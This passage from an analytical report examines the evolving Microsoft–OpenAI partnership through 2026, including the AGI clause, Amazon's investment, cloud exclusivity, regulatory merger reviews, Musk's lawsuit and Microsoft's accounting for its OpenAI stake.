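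Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research would end sooner, in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. The companies defined research as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems, and included models meant only for internal use. The definition excluded a model's architecture, its weights (the numbers set in training) and the code for running and adjusting it, and Microsoft kept its rights to all of these. Microsoft could therefore keep using OpenAI's finished models after losing access to the methods for making new ones.

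Microsoft became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to limits on computing power, but the companies set those limits far above the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services in exchange for looser restrictions. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal. OpenAI could now offer products other than its API on any cloud, and could also provide the API to US national security customers on any cloud. It could release some models for anyone to download, and Microsoft's rights no longer covered OpenAI's consumer hardware. Most API customers still had to use a service running on Azure, so Fortune was premature in writing that the deal ended Microsoft's exclusive cloud rights.

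The panel was a clear improvement on letting OpenAI decide alone whether it had achieved AGI, because OpenAI still stood to save money by declaring that it had. But the panel had no role until OpenAI made a declaration. The announcement did not explain who would choose the experts or what definition of AGI they would use, so it is unclear whether the $100 billion test still applied.

### Amazon's $50 billion

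Four months later, on 27 February 2026, Amazon announced that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, nearly four times what Microsoft had committed. It would invest $15 billion at the start and $35 billion once certain conditions were met. GeekWire's analysis of the deal documents, cited in DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, found that a public share offering before 2029 would also release the $35 billion. Amazon would owe none of that $35 billion if the two companies' cloud partnership ended first. The $50 billion was part of a $110 billion funding round that valued OpenAI at $730 billion.

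OpenAI gave Amazon a substantial role in its business. OpenAI (2026) announced that it had agreed to use 2 gigawatts of computing capacity based on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. Amazon Web Services became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks over many steps. The companies would also build a "Stateful Runtime Environment" for agents on Bedrock, Amazon's service for developing AI applications.

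This last project came close to breaching Microsoft's exclusivity. Under the October agreement, any API product that OpenAI developed with another company had to run on Azure, while other products could run anywhere. Amazon's stateful environment would give customers access to OpenAI's models, as an API does, but it would also keep the history of their requests and the agent's unfinished work. With a stateless API, the model retains nothing between requests, so the customer's software has to send all the relevant history every time.

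In a joint statement the same day, Microsoft and OpenAI said that Azure would remain the exclusive host of OpenAI's stateless APIs, even for requests that came through Amazon. Frontier would also run on Azure, although Amazon could sell it. Microsoft would receive its share of revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers, which the companies said the revenue-sharing arrangement had always covered. They also said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged.

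The companies said the Amazon deal changed none of the terms they had announced in October, but that announcement had not used the word "stateless". Unless the unpublished contract already distinguished between stateless and stateful, Microsoft had accepted a narrower form of exclusivity. That exclusivity was also likely to lose value, since Amazon called stateful environments "the next generation of how frontier models will be used". Foley writes that Microsoft "made some noises about disputing" the deal but did not go to court.

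OpenAI's documents show why it wanted more freedom. In a leaked memo, OpenAI described customer demand since the Amazon agreement as "frankly staggering", Windows Central reported. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO* reports that OpenAI warned investors in a document that its business could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended the partnership, or if OpenAI failed to find other partners. An OpenAI spokesperson called the warning a standard legal disclosure.

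### The April 2026 amendment

The distinction between stateless and stateful products lasted two months. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it could offer all its products on any cloud. Azure remains its primary cloud, and new products appear there first unless Microsoft does not support what they need. Foley saw the change largely as official permission for what OpenAI was already doing. It probably also protected Amazon's $35 billion, which depended on a cloud partnership that Microsoft might otherwise have challenged.

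Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs to 2032, but it is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI can license the same technology to others. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a revenue share at the same percentage through 2030, up to an undisclosed total cap.

The cap on OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft is $38 billion, according to The Information, which cited one person with knowledge of the arrangement. Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026) repeated the figure, and the version in The Standard adds that Reuters could not immediately verify it. At the reported rate of 20%, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion in revenue. It is unclear whether payments made before April count toward the cap.

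If the figure is right, the cap may matter more than the 2030 end date. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026), an analyst note, estimates that OpenAI will reach the cap around 2028. After that, OpenAI would keep the money it had been paying Microsoft. PitchBook's analysts argue that without the cap, OpenAI could not become cash-flow positive before its infrastructure bills peak.

In return, Microsoft gained certainty about OpenAI's payments, which now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so a declaration of AGI cannot stop them. The announcement does not mention AGI by name. Willison infers from the phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies, but adds "as far as I can tell", while Foley states it as fact.

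Most of the clause certainly no longer applies. Microsoft has no exclusive rights left that a declaration of AGI could end, and its licence to OpenAI's models has been protected from such a declaration since October. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods is less certain. Under the October agreement, that access ends in 2030 or when the panel verifies AGI, and the April announcement does not address it. A verified declaration before 2030 might therefore still end that access.

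### What the nonprofit gave up

OpenAI had designed the profit cap and the AGI clause to work together. In a 2023 passage that Willison quotes, the financial columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI building a superintelligence, paying off its investors with their capped return, and then running the technology for the benefit of humanity. The new terms rule this out because Microsoft owns shares with no limit on their value and can use OpenAI's models until 2032, however capable they become.

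Whether the nonprofit lost money depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. As a shareholder, it now benefits from any increase in OpenAI's value, without waiting for investors to reach their caps. If OpenAI becomes an ordinary, very profitable company, the nonprofit is probably better off. If AGI produces the vast profits OpenAI's founders imagined, the nonprofit may be much worse off, although the yearly increases in Microsoft's cap could have given Microsoft much of the profit that would otherwise have gone to the nonprofit.

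The nonprofit also lost some control when the AGI clause ended. Its board could previously have kept an AGI system out of Microsoft's products. The October announcement provides only for "appropriate safety guardrails" for models developed after AGI, and doesn't explain what they are or who decides whether they are adequate.

There is still a good argument for ending the clause, which gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a financial reason to deny that it had arrived. Governments and the public would want an honest answer about whether AGI existed, but the two companies best placed to give one would have been in a contract dispute. OpenAI directors who believed that AGI had arrived would also have had to consider a dispute with their largest computing supplier before saying so. Now that the payments are fixed, OpenAI has much less to gain or lose from whether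 a system is called AGI.

But this argument justifies only some of the changes. The companies could have fixed the payments while still excluding AGI systems from Microsoft's licence. OpenAI would still have had some incentive to declare AGI, since the licence is valuable too, but the expert panel could have guarded against a premature declaration. Microsoft obtained rights to models beyond AGI in October 2025, when OpenAI needed its consent to restructure. The nonprofit gave up the protection of the AGI exclusion as part of a bargain over OpenAI's funding.

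### Microsoft's alternatives to OpenAI

Microsoft began reducing its reliance on OpenAI before the April amendment. In November 2025, weeks after gaining the freedom to pursue AGI, it formed a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its consumer AI business. That month it also announced a $5 billion investment in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, which committed to buying $30 billion of Azure computing, TechCrunch reported. By June 2026 Microsoft was promoting its own advanced models. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) presented them as direct competition with OpenAI.

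Nadella told investors that summer that Microsoft was designing its AI products to be "separate from any one model family". Microsoft's investment in Anthropic produced a $3.2 billion gain in the quarter to June, according to Constellation Research. David Berry, an analyst quoted by Foley, argued that Microsoft could now choose the best models from any developer, while OpenAI would have to keep making the best ones to attract cloud providers.

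Microsoft has found other suppliers of models, but no other customer as large as OpenAI. In early 2026, Microsoft disclosed that customers had ordered $625 billion of cloud services it had not yet delivered. OpenAI accounted for 45% of that, or about $281 billion, more than nine times Anthropic's initial commitment. In August, Corden reported in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (2026) that most of Microsoft's AI revenue still came from OpenAI.

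Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI is growing quickly. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI, including the revenue share (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). In the following quarter it received $10 billion, which was about 11% of its total revenue and more than it made from Xbox (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*).

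OpenAI filed confidentially for a public share offering in June 2026, when it was valued at $852 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Microsoft and OpenAI had announced no further changes to their agreement by early December.

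## What regulators, a court and Microsoft's accounts established, 2023–2026

Microsoft's money, cloud contract and licences tied it so closely to OpenAI that competition authorities asked whether the two companies had in effect merged. Merger law applies once one company gains enough influence over another, and how much is enough varies by jurisdiction. Between 2023 and 2025, Germany, the European Union and the UK each examined the partnership and decided that they had no merger to review.

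### The merger reviews

The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, announced on 15 November 2023, two days before OpenAI's directors fired Altman, that Microsoft's investments in OpenAI were not subject to German merger control. An investor can fall under that control without a majority of the votes if its position gives it significant influence over how the other company competes. The authority found that Microsoft had gained such influence with its 2019 investment, but the law also required OpenAI to have substantial operations in Germany at the time, and OpenAI had none. By 2023 many Germans were using ChatGPT, but the authority did not treat Microsoft's later investment as a new merger. It said it would look again if Microsoft's influence grew.

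Under the EU's Merger Regulation, a merger requires a lasting change of control, meaning that one company gains the power to exercise decisive influence over another. In January 2024 the European Commission said it was checking whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI qualified. Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, announced on 28 June 2024 that it did not, because Microsoft had not acquired lasting control. The Commission continued to ask about the partnership's exclusivity terms under its separate rules on anticompetitive agreements.

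The review by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was the longest, running from December 2023 to 5 March 2025. British law distinguishes three levels of power over a company. An investor with material influence can affect the company's policy, for instance through a large minority stake. An investor with de facto control decides that policy in practice, even without a majority of the votes. A controlling interest usually means holding a majority of the votes. Moving up a level can count as a new merger, even if the companies are already connected.

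The CMA found that Microsoft had held material influence since 2019. It therefore had to decide whether the $10 billion investment and later events, including Microsoft's part in Altman's return, had given Microsoft de facto control. It concluded that Microsoft had a high level of influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. That ended the review, because without a new merger the CMA had no power under merger law to examine whether the partnership harmed competition. The CMA took into account the January 2025 agreement, made six weeks before the decision, which had reduced OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft for computing.

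The three authorities decided only that their merger rules did not cover the partnership. None found that it was good or harmless for competition. The German and British findings also show how a partnership built in stages can avoid review. Microsoft gained its influence in 2019, when OpenAI was a research laboratory with hardly any products and regulators had little reason to investigate. Microsoft then became far more important to OpenAI without crossing the next legal threshold.

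The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied the partnership under a power that lets it demand information from companies without accusing them of anything. Its staff report, published in January 2025, covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The staff found that such deals could limit other developers' access to computing and skilled engineers, make it costly for an AI company to change cloud providers, and give the cloud provider sensitive information that its competitors lack. They also noted that AI developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud. They did not conclude that any of the companies had broken the law.

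The FTC opened a wider antitrust investigation of Microsoft in late 2024, according to press reports. It covers Microsoft's cloud business, software licensing and AI, including the OpenAI partnership.

### Musk's claim against Microsoft

Musk claimed in his lawsuit that OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust created by his donations, and that Microsoft had aided and abetted them. Under California law, aiding and abetting a breach of duty requires actual knowledge of the breach and substantial help in committing it.

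Musk could more easily argue that Microsoft had helped, since it had committed $13 billion, than that it had known of a breach. A charity may lawfully own a for-profit company, and OpenAI had announced its own publicly, so Musk had to show that Microsoft knew this particular company violated a duty. His lawyers relied on Scott's 2018 email about OpenAI's donors, but Scott disputed their reading of it, and Nadella defended the partnership as commercial.

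On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers was not bound by that finding but adopted it. All the claims failed, including the one against Microsoft, and the court did not rule on their merits.

Time limits of this kind generally depend on when a plaintiff knew, or should have known, about the harm. In 2020, nearly four years before he sued, Musk complained publicly that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. Such statements helped his argument that OpenAI had changed, but made his delay in suing harder to explain.

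The verdict therefore leaves open whether Musk's donations created a trust, whether OpenAI breached it and whether Microsoft knew, so it does not establish that Microsoft behaved properly.

### How much Microsoft has delivered

Microsoft's quarterly report for September 2024 was the first to give the $13 billion total, more than a year and a half after the last tranche. By September 2025 Microsoft was also reporting how much of that commitment it had funded, which was $11.6 billion according to the filing quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*. Game Industry Library (2026), which summarises the next quarterly report, gives $11.7 billion for December. The later figures come from Microsoft's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the March quarter, and *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for the year to June.

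| Quarter ended | Funded amount | Effect of the investment on Microsoft's net income, after tax |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $11.6 billion | $3.1 billion loss |
| December 2025 | $11.7 billion | $7.6 billion gain |
| March 2026 | $11.8 billion | $14 million loss |
| June 2026 | $11.9 billion | About $0.5 billion gain |

(The June result is the annual figure minus the three earlier quarters.)

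Microsoft still owed OpenAI $1.1 billion of its commitment at the end of June 2026. It had been delivering roughly $100 million a quarter, and at that pace it would finish in early 2029. The remaining sum is small beside the $110 billion funding round that OpenAI announced in February 2026, so it can no longer give Microsoft much influence over OpenAI. Microsoft's description of the investment does not separate cash from Azure credit.

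Microsoft's as-converted stake was about 27% in December and March but about 25% by the end of June. Microsoft attributes the year's decline in its ownership to the recapitalization and "other funding activity". When OpenAI issues shares to new investors, existing shareholders own a smaller percentage of the company, even if their shares rise in value. At OpenAI's June 2026 valuation, a 25% stake would be worth $213 billion, up from $135 billion for the larger stake in October 2025.

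### Why Microsoft reported losses and then a gain

Almost none of that $213 billion appears in Microsoft's accounts, because Microsoft uses the equity method for OpenAI. This method applies when an investor has significant influence over a company but not control, and the investor records only its share of the company's gains and losses. An investor with control would normally add all of the company's revenue, costs and debts to its own. Microsoft's accountants classified its relationship with OpenAI much as the CMA did, though under different rules.

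Microsoft calculates that share using a method called hypothetical liquidation at book value, rather than the simplest method, which is to multiply OpenAI's loss by Microsoft's percentage. At the end of each period, Microsoft calculates what it would receive if OpenAI closed and distributed its net assets (what it owns minus what it owes) at the values in OpenAI's accounts. Microsoft's gain or loss is the change in that amount since the previous period, excluding money paid in or out.

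In a hypothetical example, an investor pays $100 for 25% of a start-up, and other investors pay $300 for the rest. The start-up then loses $80, leaving net assets of $320. Based on its percentage stake alone, the investor's share of the loss is $20. But if the investor is contractually entitled to get its $100 back before anyone else is paid, it would still receive $100 in a liquidation, so it reports no loss. If the other investors are paid first, they would receive $300 and the investor would receive the remaining $20, so it reports a loss of $80.

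Microsoft says it uses this method because its "liquidation rights and priorities differ from our underlying ownership interest". It gave the same reason in June 2026, eight months after the recapitalization replaced the capped profit claims with shares. Some OpenAI investors therefore still have different claims from others in a liquidation, but Microsoft does not explain where it ranks.

Estimating OpenAI's losses from Microsoft's accounts is risky. Windows Central's headline figure of an $11.5 billion loss for OpenAI in the September 2025 quarter equals Microsoft's $3.1 billion loss on OpenAI divided by its 27% stake. But the $3.1 billion is an after-tax figure, and under hypothetical liquidation accounting, Microsoft's share of a loss need not match its percentage of the shares. OpenAI clearly lost billions that quarter, but this calculation can't establish the exact amount.

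The gain in the following quarter came from dilution. Suppose that all shares in the invented start-up rank equally, so the investor's 25% of the remaining $320 is worth $80. A newcomer then pays the start-up $400 for new shares that make up 20% of the company. The investor's stake falls to 20%, but net assets rise to $720, so its share of them is now $144. The investor reports a dilution gain of $64, although it has sold no shares and received no cash.

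Microsoft reported a much larger gain of this kind when OpenAI recapitalized in October 2025. It accounts for most of the net gain for the year to June 2026:

| Year to June | Before tax | After tax |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.5 billion loss | $1.1 billion loss |
| 2025 | $4.8 billion loss | $3.6 billion loss |
| 2026 | $6.5 billion gain | $5.0 billion gain |

Over the three years, the results almost cancel out, leaving a gain of about $285 million before tax. That total is a poor guide to the investment's performance because losses reduced Microsoft's profits as OpenAI spent its money, while most of the increase in OpenAI's market value never entered the accounts. At the end of June 2026, Microsoft valued all its equity-method investments, including OpenAI, at $12.0 billion on its balance sheet.

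Nadella used the market value when he told investors on Microsoft's October 2025 earnings call that "we have roughly 10Xed our investment". Both valuations are legitimate. The accounts record Microsoft's claim on OpenAI's net assets, while Nadella's figure depends on the price that new investors had recently paid. Microsoft would need to sell its shares to realise that value, and a holding of this size could be hard to sell without lowering the price.

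The swings also distort Microsoft's reported profits. Microsoft (2026) reported that its net income rose 60% in the December 2025 quarter, or 23% without the OpenAI investment. The effect has since shrunk. Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) reports that the investment added $207 million to net income in the September 2026 quarter.

Microsoft publishes the adjusted figures to make its underlying business easier to see. They remove only the gains and losses on its OpenAI investment, so they still include the profit Microsoft makes by selling services to OpenAI. In a year when OpenAI loses money, an investor looking only at the adjusted profit would see the profit from those sales but not the loss on the investment.

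### The trade the investment produced

Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 was $24.1 billion, about 7% of its total revenue and twice the total it had paid into OpenAI since 2019. Microsoft published the figure because accounting rules treat a company held under the equity method as a related party, whose dealings with the investor need separate disclosure. Microsoft's description of the investment in its March 2026 report included no revenue figure, although it was already using the equity method.

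Revenue then grew faster. Bishop reported $10 billion for the September 2026 quarter, up from an average of about $6 billion a quarter in the previous year. The $10 billion exceeded Microsoft's quarterly revenue from search and advertising, and its quarterly revenue from Windows PC licences and Surface devices.

Little of Microsoft's recent revenue from OpenAI can be its own investment coming back as sales, a common suspicion about such deals that the FTC's staff also raised. Between the end of September 2025 and the end of June 2026, Microsoft delivered only about $300 million to OpenAI, so OpenAI must have paid its bills almost entirely with money from its customers and other investors. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI therefore depends on OpenAI's ability to keep selling and raising funds. The suspicion may describe the early years well, since Nadella expected much of the first $1 billion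 to return to Microsoft.

OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June 2026. This equaled about three months of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI at the year's average rate, while Microsoft's usual terms require payment within 30 to 60 days. OpenAI may not have been paying late, because its payment terms are not public and its purchases were growing quickly, so the unpaid bills probably covered less than three months. The debt was more than five times the funding Microsoft still had to provide as an investor, and Microsoft might not collect all of it if OpenAI ran short of cash.

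Bloomberg estimated that most of Microsoft's AI revenue comes from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft's AI business is booming*. The newsletter Where's Your Ed At quotes Bloomberg's method, which assumed that Microsoft's AI business had kept growing at the 123% annual rate reported for March. That would have produced about $34 billion in sales over the year, and OpenAI's $24.1 billion is about 71% of that. The estimate depends on the growth assumption and on treating all of OpenAI's payments as AI sales, but OpenAI's share would have fallen below half only if the total had exceeded $48 billion.

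Microsoft's disclosure combines OpenAI's purchases of cloud services with its revenue-share payments and does not give the cost of serving OpenAI. Microsoft's profit on the $24.1 billion could therefore vary widely depending on the split, because a revenue-share payment costs almost nothing to collect, whereas a cloud sale has to cover chips, electricity and data centres. Microsoft's cloud business as a whole had a gross margin of 66% that year, but a customer buying computing on OpenAI's scale may well have negotiated much lower prices.

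Without the split, outsiders also cannot tell how quickly OpenAI is approaching the reported $38 billion cap on its revenue-share payments. Once OpenAI reaches the cap, Microsoft will lose what is probably its most profitable income from OpenAI. Microsoft's accounts do not yet show how large that income is.
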